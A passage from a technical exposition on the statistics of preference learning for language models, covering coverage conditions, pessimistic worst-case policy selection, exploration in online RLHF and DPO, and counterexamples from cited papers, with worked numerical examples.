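A model with continuous weights has infinitely many settings, so ln|F| is infinite. Ye and colleagues note that their results extend to an infinite class if it has a finite *covering number*. This is the smallest number N(ε) of functions such that every candidate is within ε of at least one of them on every pair. The proof applies the finite argument to these N(ε) functions and adds an error term for replacing each candidate with a nearby function. ln N(ε) then replaces ln|F|. With d adjustable weights, N(ε) is roughly (1/ε)^d, so ln N(ε) is about d ln(1/ε).

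For 1,000 weights and ε = 0.001, R is about 13,800. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the sum of squared distances over n comparisons is at most n. With fewer than about 13,800 comparisons, the constraint would exclude no models.

For large neural networks, the same count gives a radius too large to be useful. Ye and colleagues trained a preference model with eight billion weights on about 700,000 comparisons, which would give a radius of about 110 billion. A pretrained network probably has far fewer effective degrees of freedom than weights, but these theorems do not provide a number for them. In practice, practitioners either tune the radius or replace the whole set with a handful of separately trained models, and both approaches lose the formal guarantee that P contains p\*.

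### Choosing comparisons that reduce disagreement

A new label can narrow P only if the models in P disagree about the pair being compared. A label can be hard to predict even when the models agree. If people have preferred A to the standard response in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, the next label is still close to a coin toss, but it would barely narrow P because every plausible model already has a preference probability near 0.6. For a response with a plausible range of 0.3 to 1, ten more labels would rule out much of that range.

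The likelihood set stays valid even if the developer uses earlier labels to choose the next pair. Whichever pair the developer chooses, the likelihood ratio for its label averages 1 given everything before it, so the bound on the product of the ratios still holds. A Hoeffding interval loses its guarantee if the developer keeps asking about a pair until the result looks favourable.

Ye and colleagues use new comparisons because they doubt that a fixed dataset can cover the policies that training produces. They cite earlier RLHF runs in which the trained policy's probability for a response was on average more than exp(25), or about 70 billion, times the starting model's. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between a seven-billion-parameter chat model and a two-billion-parameter one from the same family, when one supplied training data for the other.

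Their online algorithm works in rounds and uses two policies. In each round the developer:

1. fits p̂ to all comparisons collected so far;
2. computes the *main policy*, which is unbeatable under p̂ once both sides pay a KL penalty;
3. finds a second policy, the *enhancer*, whose comparisons with the main policy are the most uncertain;
4. draws m prompts, takes one response from each policy, and asks people which is better.

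The measure of uncertainty in the third step is the ratio

Γ(π, ν) = max over p in F of |p(π, ν) − p̂(π, ν)| / √(λ + D(p)),

where D(p) is the squared disagreement between p and p̂ on past comparisons, averaged within each round and added over rounds, and λ is a small constant. The ratio is large if some candidate agrees with p̂ on all the old data and disagrees sharply about the new comparison.

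The *eluder coefficient* of a class measures how long such disagreements can keep turning up. It is the largest total that the squared ratios, each capped at 1, can reach over T rounds under any choice of policies. For scores that are linear in d features, it grows roughly as d times the logarithm of T, because models can disagree in only a limited number of independent directions. The coefficient is much larger for a class that could assign any value to every pair, since each untested pair can bring a new disagreement.

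The theorem follows from an average. If T is at least twice the eluder coefficient, some round has a capped squared ratio of at most 1/2. The enhancer had the largest ratio in that round, so no other rival had a larger one. With

m = 18 T ln(2T|F|/δ)/ε²

comparisons per round, the main policy of that round is then within ε of unbeatable, counting the KL penalties, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem does not identify the round, so the developer has to pick the policy on a validation set. The numbers are also large. For an eluder coefficient of 10, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula asks for 20 rounds of about 740,000 comparisons each, or almost 15 million labels, to guarantee a win rate of about 0.4 against every rival.

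The main policy in this algorithm is a plug-in policy, and the enhancer looks for uncertain comparisons, which is the opposite of pessimism. This makes sense while people are still giving labels, because if p̂ overrates a response, one of the policies is likely to produce it, people will reject it, and the next fit will correct the mistake. Once data collection stops, nobody corrects such mistakes before users see them, and the developer can apply the worst-case rule to the set of plausible models that the new data have narrowed.

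Finding the most uncertain policy is not feasible for a language model, so Ye and colleagues' experiments use a cruder enhancer. It samples four responses from the main policy and keeps the winner of a small tournament among them. This tends to pick good responses but does not measure uncertainty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds on prompts from a set of 60,000, with an 8-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. According to the same preference model, the result beat a model trained on one fixed batch 78% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares responses with its own, the win rate was 17.7%, against 9.4% for the fixed-batch model. The experiments do not include an online version that takes both responses from the main policy, so the gain may come from fresh data in general and not from the enhancer.

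### Is it enough to sample from the current policy?

The simplest way to collect new comparisons is to draw both responses from the policy being trained, label them, update the policy and repeat. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* why this can work well without seeking out uncertain comparisons. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target policy than the old one. Its responses then cover the target better, so the second batch is more informative, and so on.

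They prove this for Bradley-Terry preferences, policies governed by linear features, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let C measure how much more the features can vary under the target policy than under the policy that supplies the data, let R now limit the distance from the starting policy's parameters to the target's, and let ε be the error the developer will accept. Leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, the numbers of comparisons needed are:

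- C/ε² if all comparisons come from the starting policy
- the larger of R²/ε² and C ln(R/ε) if each batch comes from the latest policy.

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the first case requires a million comparisons and the second about 39,000. In the first case, the starting policy's poor coverage multiplies the total number of comparisons. In the second, it mainly determines how large the batches must be for the policy to improve at all.

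That first hurdle can be very large, because C can grow exponentially with R. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with general preferences in which a standard method that samples only from its current policy makes no real progress until the number of comparisons is exponential in 1/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. At β = 0.01, the paper's bound implies that, with 95% probability, the policy stays at least a fixed distance from unbeatable for about 900 million sampled pairs. The weak penalty makes it worthwhile to give responses that the reference policy almost never gives, but a policy that learns only from its own samples does not encounter them.

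Their remedy again adds an explorer. It is the sampling policy under which the current policy and some alternative could differ most, relative to how closely past pairs tie the two together. A second term in the training objective keeps each new policy close to the last. The resulting bound on total error over T rounds grows roughly as √T and has no exponential dependence on 1/β, although the number of labels per round grows as the cube of the round number. A more demanding version searches for uncertain responses to each prompt separately. Its total error grows only with the logarithm of T, in proportion to

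d ln(T|F|/δ)/β,

where d is now the eluder coefficient. But it requires solving a two-player game exactly in every round.

The exponential lower bound describes the worst case, and Nan and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary training does much better. At β = 0.0025, the bound would allow training to fail even after an astronomical number of comparisons. Yet three rounds of the standard method, with 20,000 prompts per round, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.8% to 53.7%. A simplified version of the exploring method scored 52.0% at the same settings. It did better than the standard method only with larger update steps, where it reached 58.3% and the standard method fell to 30.2%. The simplified version includes both the explorer and the stabilising term, so this result doesn't show which of them helped, though the stabilising term is a natural explanation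 for a gain that appears only with large steps.

Kim and colleagues' experiments support the value of fresh data, with a similar complication. On general chat prompts, three rounds of DPO on the latest policy's responses raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes over a fixed dataset raised it to 41.3%. On summarisation, the on-policy version improved over five rounds, while the fixed-data version levelled off early and then got worse. But the fixed data for summarisation came from the first round alone, so the on-policy version also had five times as many labels. Its advantage could have come from both better-placed comparisons and more of them.

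Kim and colleagues also propose a way to avoid the dependence on C. Before training, the developer computes a distribution over prompts and responses that keeps the prediction variance low for every response, a classical idea from experimental design. Half of each batch comes from this fixed distribution and half from the current policy. With d features, two rounds of about dR²/ε² comparisons are then enough. The calculation needs known features and a separate optimisation for every prompt, and the theorem assumes that scores explain preferences. With general preferences, a design would have to cover pairs of responses, including those that a rival might choose.

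Other methods start from a pool of candidate pairs and choose which to label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of the field, describes rules that select the pairs whose labels are expected to be most informative given the current confidence region. It notes that annotators differ in reliability, so the developer may also want to choose whom to ask. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bounds the number of labels according to how hard the particular problem is, and also gives a simpler greedy rule based on uncertainty.

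These rules do not always beat random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a rule that selects first by the policy's uncertainty and then by the reward gap, and finds that it struggles to beat random selection with the same number of labels. This is probably because a strong current model already produces varied and relevant responses, so a random pair from it is informative enough. Careful selection should matter more when the important responses are rare, as in Nan and colleagues' constructed case.

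### Asking only what could change the decision

A developer who has a particular decision to make does not need a narrow range for every pair. Research on preference elicitation, where a system questions a user before recommending something, has long used this fact. A common criterion there is the minimax regret rule mentioned earlier. With a fixed rival μ, the maximum regret of a policy π is

max over p in P of max over π′ of [p(π′, μ) − p(π, μ)],

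the most that the developer could lose by choosing π instead of the best alternative. Boutilier (2012) recommends the criterion for cases where no probability distribution over the user's possible utility functions is available, which is also the position of a developer who has only a plausible set.

In the earlier example with A as the rival, B's preference over A ranges from 0.55 to 0.75 and C's from 0.30 to 0.95. Suppose there is also a response D with a range of 0.05 to 0.50, the values vary independently within their ranges, and the developer must commit to one response. B has the lowest maximum regret, 0.40, which occurs if B is at 0.55 and C is at 0.95. Narrowing D's range would waste labels, even though it is more than twice as wide as B's, because D's highest value is below B's lowest. Comparisons of C with A are much more useful. If they narrow C's range to 0.70–0.85, the developer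 switches to C and the maximum regret falls to 0.05. If they narrow it to 0.30–0.50, the developer keeps B and the regret is zero.

The *current-solution* strategy automates this reasoning by choosing questions about the quantities that determine the regret of the current choice, here the preferences for B and C. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares it, in simulated planning problems with unknown rewards, with a strategy that always halves the widest remaining range. Combined with minimax regret, the current-solution strategy found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, less than one per unknown reward. Proving that the policy was nearly optimal took more questions, because the proof has to rule out every plausible alternative.

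The best question also depends on how the developer will use the answer. On randomly generated problems, *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) compares questions chosen to raise worst-case utility with questions chosen to lower worst-case regret. Each kind did better on the measure it was chosen to improve, and the regret questions took more computation. A developer who plans to apply the worst-case rule should therefore favour comparisons that could raise the highest floor. In the example, these are again comparisons of C with A, because only a lack of data keeps C's floor low.

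*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out two drawbacks of such targeted questions. First, minimax regret measures how large the remaining loss could be after each answer, but it gives no advance bound on the number of questions needed to reach a given level. Second, a low regret for one set of options does not generally carry over to another. If a developer asked only about B and C, and a later rival made D a good answer, the developer would have little evidence on D, whereas comparisons chosen to narrow the whole set of plausible models would remain useful.

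## When does the guarantee extend to every rival?

Against a fixed rival that the developer can copy, the policy chosen by the worst-case rule wins at least half the time. No policy can copy every rival, so this argument no longer holds if an adversary picks the rival after seeing the chosen policy. The chosen policy may then lose to some rival more than half the time. How much more often depends mainly on what can be learned from the data about a different policy, the unbeatable one.

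### The bound and its proof

Let W(π) be the lowest value of p(π, ν) over all rivals ν and all models p in the plausible set P. The rule selects the policy π̂ with the highest W. Let π\* be an unbeatable policy under the true preference function p\*, and let width(π, ν) be the largest disagreement between two members of P about π against ν. If P contains p\*, the following holds for every rival ν:

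1. p\*(π̂, ν) ≥ W(π̂), because W(π̂) is a minimum over models that include p\* and rivals that include ν.
2. W(π̂) ≥ W(π\*), because no policy has a higher W than π̂.
3. W(π\*) = p̃(π\*, ν̃), where p̃ is the model and ν̃ the rival least favourable to π\*.
4. p̃(π\*, ν̃) ≥ p\*(π\*, ν̃) − width(π\*, ν̃), because p̃ and p\* are both in P.
5. p\*(π\*, ν̃) ≥ 1/2, because π\* is unbeatable.

Therefore

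p\*(π̂, ν) ≥ 1/2 − width(π\*, ν̃) for every rival ν.

The bound has no term for errors about π̂ because uncertainty about π̂ can only lower W(π̂), and by line 2, W(π̂) is still at least W(π\*). The same reasoning gives a less useful bound for the plug-in policy. That policy is unbeatable under p̂, so its true preference over ν is at least 1/2 minus the error of p̂ on that comparison. For this bound to be useful, the developer would need accurate estimates for whichever policy training selects, and training favours policies that p̂ overrates.

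Suppose there are three responses, and the plausible values vary independently within their ranges:

| Comparison | True preference | Best fit | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| B over C | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 to 1 |

Nobody compared B with C, so the best fit for that pair is arbitrary. Under the true preferences, no policy beats always answering A. But under p̂, C beats A 51% of the time and B 90% of the time, so the plug-in policy always answers C. People actually prefer B to C 80% of the time, so the plug-in policy's true preference against B is only 0.20.

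The worst case for always answering A is 0.42, against C, so the policy the rule chooses must have a W of at least 0.42. The chosen policy answers A 79% of the time and C otherwise, which raises W to about 0.44. The true preference for this mixture is at least 0.49 against every rival. The general bound guarantees only 0.36, which is 1/2 minus the width of 0.14 on A against C. It is lower because it assumes a preference of only 1/2 for A over C and subtracts the full width of the range. Complete ignorance about B against C does not affect the bound.

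Lines 1 to 4 still hold if we replace π\* with any other policy. So even if the data cover the unbeatable policy poorly, the developer can still benefit from good data on a slightly weaker one. For example, suppose no rival beats some policy more than 53% of the time, and the plausible models disagree by at most 0.02 about that policy against its worst rival. Then the true preference for π̂ over any rival is at least 0.45.

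The developer does not know π\* and so cannot evaluate the bound, but can use it to identify which data would raise W(π̂), the floor that the developer can compute.

### How many comparisons the guarantee needs

Ye and colleagues turn the width into a number of comparisons. Their offline algorithm applies the rule to the squared-distance set described earlier. Both policies pay a KL penalty, so the value of π against ν under p is

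J(π, ν) = p(π, ν) − β KL(π‖π₀) + β KL(ν‖π₀).

The penalties change little in the proof because they do not depend on the preference model, so they cancel wherever the proof compares two models on the same pair of policies. π\* is now the policy that is unbeatable when the penalties are applied to both sides. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) sets out this version as a sum of five differences. Four of them are at most zero, and the fifth is the gap between the true and the pessimistic value of π\* against ν̃.

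To bound that gap, Ye and colleagues define a coverage coefficient C. It is the largest value, over all rivals ν and all candidates p, of

[p(π\*, ν) − p̂(π\*, ν)]² / (average of [p(y, y′) − p̂(y, y′)]² over pairs from the data policy).

C is large if some candidate agrees closely with p̂ on comparisons like the recorded ones but disagrees sharply about π\* against some rival. With n comparisons and a class F of candidates that includes p\*, their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value of π̂ against every rival is at least 1/2 minus

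4 √(2 ln(|F|/δ) C/n).

The bound follows in three steps. Write L for ln(|F|/δ).

- With the radius 2L derived earlier, every model in P has a total squared distance from p̂ of at most 2L on the n recorded pairs.
- The recorded pairs are a sample from the data policy. A standard concentration inequality, applied to every two candidates at once, implies that n/2 times the average squared distance under the data policy exceeds the recorded total by at most 2L. The average is therefore at most 8L/n.
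- By the definition of C, every model in P is then within √(8LC/n) of p̂ on π\* against any rival. Both p\* and p̃ are in P, so they differ by at most twice that, which equals the expression above.

Ye and colleagues' proof uses the smaller radius mentioned earlier, but it ends with a constant of 2√2, while the theorem states 4. The difference is large enough to cover the correction to the radius. Strictly, the first two steps can each fail with probability δ, so the bound holds with probability 1 − 2δ. This hardly changes the bound, because δ enters only through a logarithm.

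With δ = 0.05, the theorem gives:

| Candidates | C | Comparisons | Largest shortfall from 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1 | 10,000 | 0.23 |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 215,000 | 0.05 |
| 10¹² | 1 | 10,000 | 0.31 |
| 10⁶ | 100 | 10,000 | 2.3 (no guarantee) |
| 10⁶ | 100 | 21.5 million | 0.05 |

Squaring the number of candidates raises the shortfall at 10,000 comparisons from 0.23 to only 0.31. Coverage matters much more, because the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to C. At 10,000 comparisons, the guarantee rules nothing out once C exceeds about 4.6, because a preference can't be more than 1/2 below 1/2.

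These figures are for the penalised value J. The guarantee for the preference itself weakens as the rival moves away from the reference policy, as with the earlier certificate. At β = 0.01, the guarantee is another 0.2 lower for a rival with a KL of 20 from that policy.

Ye and colleagues also analyse a variant that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the estimated preference. The penalty still depends on a search over all candidate models, now done separately for each prompt. The bound has the same form, but its coverage coefficient is at least as large, because the most misleading model may now differ from prompt to prompt.

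### Which comparisons the data must cover

C is finite only if the data limit errors on comparisons between the unbeatable policy and every possible rival. This condition is called *unilateral coverage*. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, introduced it for games in which one player tries to maximise a payoff and the other to minimise it. A learner has a fixed log of the players' actions and payoffs, and must use it to find an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Cui and Du compare three conditions on the log, which translate to preferences as follows. Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses and always answering A is unbeatable.

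| Condition | What the data must cover | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy coverage | The unbeatable policy | Response A |
| Unilateral coverage | The unbeatable policy against every rival | The 999 pairs that include A |
| Uniform coverage | Every policy against every other | All 499,500 pairs |

Unilateral coverage is a much weaker requirement than uniform coverage, but meeting it can still take a lot of data. Suppose there are ten responses, each pair has its own free parameter, and the data policy produces all ten equally often. Each pair of different responses then makes up 2% of the comparisons, so C is 1/0.02 = 50. If every comparison instead paired A with one of the other nine responses, equally often, each pair would make up a ninth of the data and C would fall to 9, but the developer would have to know in advance to test A.

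Cui and Du prove that no weaker condition is enough in general. Their proof uses two small games that differ in a single payoff. The first player chooses a row and wants a high payoff, and the second chooses a column and wants a low one:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The log contains every combination except a₂ with b₁. If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is a₁ with b₁, because the first player would get less by switching to a₂ and the second would concede more by switching to b₂. If the missing payoff is 1, the equilibrium is a₂ with b₂. In both games the log includes the equilibrium and lacks only one deviation from it, but no amount of such data can show which game the players are in.

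The *duality gap* measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to the best reply to the other's strategy, so it is zero only at an equilibrium. For any pair of strategies, the duality gaps in these two games add up to at least 0.5, so whatever the learner does, the gap is at least 0.25 in one of them. Choosing each player's action by coin toss gives a gap of exactly 0.25 in both.

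Cui and Du also give a pessimistic algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium whenever unilateral coverage holds, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. Unilateral coverage is therefore sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. It is not necessary for every dataset, since a missing comparison does no harm if its outcome is known some other way. Zhang and colleagues still assume unilateral coverage, although their method for KL-regularised games uses no pessimism and its error shrinks faster.

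### Covering the unbeatable policy alone is not enough

Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is also insufficient for preference learning. Cui and Du's two games do not establish this, because they lack the symmetry of preferences. A developer knows without any data that p(y, y) = 1/2 and that p(y, y′) + p(y′, y) = 1, and this knowledge might have made single-policy coverage sufficient.

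Their construction has one prompt, four responses and only two candidate preference functions:

| Comparison | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of a, b and c | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a over d | 1/2 | 0 |
| b over d | 0 | 1/2 |
| c over d | 1 | 0 |

Always answering a is unbeatable under model 1 because a ties with everything, and the same is true of b under model 2. Suppose the data policy gives a and b 40% of the time each, c the other 20%, and d never. The data then cover a and b well, since a policy that always gives one of them is only 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely to give it as the data policy is. The theorem allows this ratio to be as low as 2. But every recorded comparison is a coin toss under both models, so the labels contain no information about which model is true.

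No single policy does well under both. Let π(a) be the probability that policy π gives a, and so on. Under model 1, the strongest rival beats π with a probability that exceeds 1/2 by at least half the larger of π(b) − π(c) and π(d). Under model 2, always answering d beats π with a probability that exceeds 1/2 by half of π(a) + π(c). The larger of two numbers is at least their average, so the two excesses add up to at least

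(π(b) − π(c) + π(d))/4 + (π(a) + π(c))/2 = (1 + π(a))/4,

where the equality holds because the four probabilities add up to one. One of the excesses is therefore at least 1/8, which means that under one of the models some rival beats the policy at least 62.5% of the time. More comparisons would not help, and neither would a smaller class of candidates, since two is already the fewest that leave any doubt.

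Huang and colleagues state the result as an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 for any algorithm and any number of comparisons. They measure preferences on a scale from −1 to 1 and add the losses of both players, so a rival that wins with probability 1/2 + e produces a gap of 4e. On this scale, the calculation above gives a gap of 1/2. Their smaller figure of 1/8 comes from a general inequality about distinguishing two hypotheses, and corresponds to a rival that wins about 53% of the time.

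The worst-case rule does as well here as any method can. It answers b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each, and its W of 0.375 is a valid lower bound under both models. A plug-in rule would have to pick one of two models that fit the data equally well. If it picked model 1 and always answered a while model 2 was true, people would prefer d every time. The data limit the worst-case rule because they contain no comparison with d.

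### With scores, one covered policy is enough

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the four-response problem does not arise. If a, b and c tie, they have the same score, so d must be better than all three, worse than all three or equal to them. If the data cover an unbeatable policy, d cannot be better. Any mixture of a, b and c is then unbeatable, and the developer doesn't need to learn how d compares with them.

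Zhan and colleagues prove the general result for their rule, which chooses the policy whose average reward exceeds that of a reference distribution by the most in the worst case. The proof follows the one above, with a target policy in place of π\* and without the rival ν̃, so the only remaining error is in comparing the target with the reference distribution. If the target is the best policy and the data cover it, the chosen policy's average reward is close to the highest possible.

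This also protects against every rival. Suppose the average reward of π̂ is within ε of always giving the highest-scoring response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer a response that scores x below the best one to that best one with probability at least 1/2 − x/4. No rival can do better than the best response to each prompt, so

p\*(π̂, ν) ≥ 1/2 − ε/4 for every rival ν.

In Zhan and colleagues' theorem, ε is at most a constant times

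C_r κ √(ln(N/δ)/n),

where N measures the size of the reward class. C_r is the largest ratio between a reward function's error on the target against the reference distribution and its typical error on the data. If the reference is one side of the recorded comparisons, C_r is at most the square root of the largest ratio between the target's probability for a response and the data's. It can be much smaller if the reward functions have a simple structure, and it is zero if the target is the reference itself.

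The factor κ comes from working with scores, because one-sided comparisons give little information about the size of a score gap. For rewards between 0 and 5, κ is about 150. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to κ², so the factor multiplies it by more than 22,000. Ye and colleagues' bound for general preferences has no such factor, because it concerns probabilities directly.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* gives sharper results for rewards that are linear in d known features. Its pessimistic method has an error of order √(d/n) times a coverage coefficient for the target policy. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for all problems with equally good coverage. The plug-in failure mentioned earlier occurs in a problem with four responses. There, the plug-in policy's expected loss is at least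 0.1 for any n, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

Covering only one policy is enough under the stronger assumption that a reward function can represent people's preferences. Circular preferences, as in the three-person example, violate this assumption, so these theorems don't apply to them. A developer who is unsure whether the assumption is true has to either collect comparisons against many possible rivals or accept a guarantee that may not hold.

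### How well do preference data cover a language model?

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Zhan and colleagues prove that when people compare whole sequences, it is not enough for the data to cover each step the target policy takes. That coverage is enough in standard reinforcement learning, where the learner observes a reward at every step.

They first show that in some problems with H steps, the target policy is at most C times as likely as the data policy to reach any particular step, but C^H times as likely to produce some whole sequence (1,024 times if C = 2 and H = 10). They then prove that if only the ratio for single steps is bounded, every method will, in some problem, have a loss that more comparisons cannot remove. This holds even if the true reward is a sum of rewards for single steps, because a label on a whole sequence does not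 show which step earned it. If the ratio for whole sequences is bounded by C, the unavoidable loss is of order √((C − 1)/n) once n is large, which nearly matches what their method achieves. Kang and Oh conclude that learning from a fixed set of preferences is strictly harder than learning from a fixed log of rewards.

Asking people to compare single steps would relax the condition. Zhan and colleagues show that, with such comparisons, a plug-in rule succeeds if one side of the comparisons covers the best policy's steps and the other covers every available alternative, provided the best step is usually better by a clear margin. This requirement is similar to unilateral coverage, but applies to single steps instead of whole responses.

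Probability ratios for whole responses grow quickly with length. If each token's probability rises by about 13%, the ratio for a 200-token response reaches exp(25), the average mentioned earlier. Ye and colleagues measured a KL of 456 between two chat models from Google's Gemma family, which implies an average probability ratio of at least exp(456), or about 10¹⁹⁸. They infer that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios".

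Their evidence is indirect, however. Probability ratios determine coverage only if the preference model can assign an unrelated value to every response. For example, if preferences depended only on accuracy and politeness, data in which both varied widely would cover a new response well, even if its exact wording were improbable. Neither Gemma model is known to be close to unbeatable, and Ye and colleagues did not compute C for an actual preference model. The true coefficient could therefore be far smaller than these ratios suggest. But C is a maximum over all rivals, and a rival may produce text unlike anything in the data. Even a preference model with a simple structure may be badly wrong about such text.

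## What happens when a rival may use responses the data never compared?

Gaps in the data weaken the guarantee against every rival, and they can also shift the policy chosen by the worst-case rule towards untested responses.

### One untested response takes half the policy

Gupta and colleagues show this with an example that has three responses and no KL penalties. People have compared y₁ with y₂ so often that every plausible model has p(y₁, y₂) = 1. Nobody has compared y₃ with anything, so p(y₁, y₃) and p(y₂, y₃) can each take any value from 0 to 1. Most people who saw these data would choose y₁.

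Let π₁, π₂ and π₃ be the probabilities that policy π gives to the three responses. Under any one model, a rival that mixes responses does no better than its best single response, so it is enough to check three rivals:

| The rival always answers | Worst plausible model for π | Preference for π over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | y₁ always beats y₃ | π₁/2 |
| y₂ | y₂ always beats y₃ | π₁ + π₂/2 |
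| y₃ | y₃ always beats y₁ and y₂ | π₃/2 |

The value for y₂ is never below the value for y₁, so the worst case is W(π) = min(π₁, π₃)/2. Since π₁ and π₃ add up to at most 1, the smaller of them is at most 1/2, and W(π) is at most 0.25. The only policy that reaches 0.25 answers y₁ half the time and y₃ half the time. Always answering y₁ has a worst case of 0, because y₃ might beat it every time. Gupta and colleagues derive the same policy and value, but their derivation contains a misprint. To obtain the bound π₃/2, it sets the two unknown preferences to 1 when they have to be 0.

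The rule therefore chooses a policy that answers y₃ half the time, though nothing is known about that response. How much this hurts depends on γ, the true preference for y₁ over y₃. People prefer always answering y₁ to the chosen policy with probability 1/4 + γ/2, which is 75% if y₃ is worthless. Gupta and colleagues give this probability as 1/2 + γ/2, but that would require y₁ to beat a copy of itself every time. It would also contradict the floor of 0.25, which implies that no rival is preferred to the chosen policy more than 75% of the time.

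They conclude that the chosen policy can do arbitrarily badly against a policy that the data cover. This is true if there are more untested responses. With k of them, and nothing known about any pair that includes one, the same calculation gives

W(π) = (smallest probability that π gives to y₁ or to any untested response)/2.

The best policy spreads its answers evenly over y₁ and the k untested responses. For k = 99, it gives y₁ only 1% of the time, its floor is 0.005, and people might prefer y₁ to its answers 99.5% of the time.

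When only one response is missing, a few comparisons fix the problem. If people compare y₁ with y₃ ten times and choose y₁ eight times, Hoeffding's inequality at the 95% level puts p(y₁, y₃) between 0.37 and 1. The chosen policy then gives y₃ 21% of the time instead of 50%, and the floor rises to 0.40. If people choose y₁ 80 times out of 100, the range starts at 0.66 and the chosen policy always gives y₁. But a language model can write far too many responses to test them all.

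### Why pessimism about rewards stays close to the data

Pessimism about rewards does not behave this way. Suppose each response has a score, and the baseline y₂ scores 0. The data show that y₁ scores 5, but y₃ could score anywhere between −10 and 10. In the worst case, the average reward of π is 5π₁ − 10π₃, so the developer always answers y₁. The possibility that y₃ scores 10 does not change this choice, because it does not lower the reward for answering y₁.

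That possibility does matter if an adversary picks the rival. W(π) then accounts for a rival that answers y₃, which could beat y₁ almost every time. Ignorance about y₃ therefore counts against both policies that use y₃ and policies that don't, so the rule mixes the two to limit this risk.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of theory, contrasts optimism, which encourages a learner to leave the distribution of its data, with pessimism, which encourages it to stay there. This contrast holds for rewards and for preferences against a fixed rival that the data cover. For example, if the rival always answers y₁, answering y₃ has a worst-case preference of 0, while answering y₁ guarantees 1/2. The contrast can fail when the rival may use responses outside the data. Pessimistic reward-based methods can compete with any policy that the data cover well. *Provably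 avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* treats this ability as the benchmark for robustness to overoptimisation.

The problem can occur without circular preferences, although Gupta and colleagues attribute it to the fact that general preferences allow them. In one of the example's damaging possibilities, y₃ is best, then y₁, then y₂. In the other, y₁ is best, then y₂, then y₃. Scores can represent both rankings. If a developer used Bradley-Terry models with the scores above and still guarded against every rival, the rule would again split its answers almost evenly between y₁ and y₃. The reward-based method is protected because it measures every policy against the same baseline.

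### Allowing only rivals that the data cover

Gupta and colleagues address this by limiting the rivals while leaving the developer free to choose any policy. In the example, the adversary may then use only y₁ and y₂. This removes the last row of the table, so the worst case becomes π₁/2. The best policy always answers y₁ and has a value of 1/2. Whatever the truth about y₃, people prefer this policy at least half the time to any rival that uses only y₁ and y₂.

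A developer of a language model cannot simply ban the responses that are missing from the data, because almost every possible response is missing. Gupta and colleagues instead ask how far the data limit disagreement about a comparison. In their definition, a set R of policies is covered with constant C if, for any two policies π and ν in R and any two models p₁ and p₂ in the plausible set P,

average of (p₁ − p₂)² over pairs from π and ν ≤ C × average of (p₁ − p₂)² over pairs from the data policy.

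On the right, the data policy supplies both responses independently. The restricted rule then selects the policy that attains

max over π of min over ν in R of min over p in P of p(π, ν).

With C = 1, R can always contain the data policy itself. A larger C admits more rivals but weakens the guarantee against them.

The condition applies to pairs of policies, so a developer can't always decide whether one policy belongs to R without knowing which others do. Suppose the data policy gives y₁ 80% of the time and y₂ and y₃ 10% each, and every pair has its own free parameter. Then 16% of the comparisons are between y₁ and y₂, 16% between y₁ and y₃, and only 2% between y₂ and y₃. With C = 10, two policies that each give a single response can both belong to R only if their pair makes up at least 10% of the comparisons. R can therefore contain the policy that always answers y₁ and either the one that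 always answers y₂ or the one that always answers y₃, but not all three.

A stricter condition avoids this choice. Let R contain every policy that gives each response at most √C times as often as the data policy does. Any pair of responses is then at most √C × √C = C times as likely to come from two members of R as from the data policy, so the definition holds. A developer can compute the ratio for any particular response from the probabilities the language models assign to it, but can't do this for every response. The condition also excludes most policies of interest. If √C is 10, a rival's probability for each token in a 200-token response can exceed the data policy's by only about 1.2% on average.

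The definition is less strict when preferences have a simple structure. Suppose p(y, y′) = w·φ(y, y′), where φ lists known features of the pair and w contains unknown weights. Let Σ(π, ν) be the average of φφᵀ over pairs from π and ν, and let Σ be the same average over pairs from the data policy. Two policies then satisfy the condition if

uᵀ Σ(π, ν) u ≤ C uᵀ Σ u for every direction u.

For example, suppose the only feature is a difference in politeness, and its average squared value in the data is 1. With C = 4, R can include rivals for which this average is up to 4, even if they write sentences that never occur in the data. But if a feature never varied in the data, R cannot include two policies whose responses differ in it.

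The definition also assumes that one policy writes both responses in each comparison, so people often compare two responses that are common in the data. If a developer always compares one company's model with another's, two common responses from the same model may never be compared. In that case, the average on the right should be over the pairs that people actually compared.

### The guarantee and its proof

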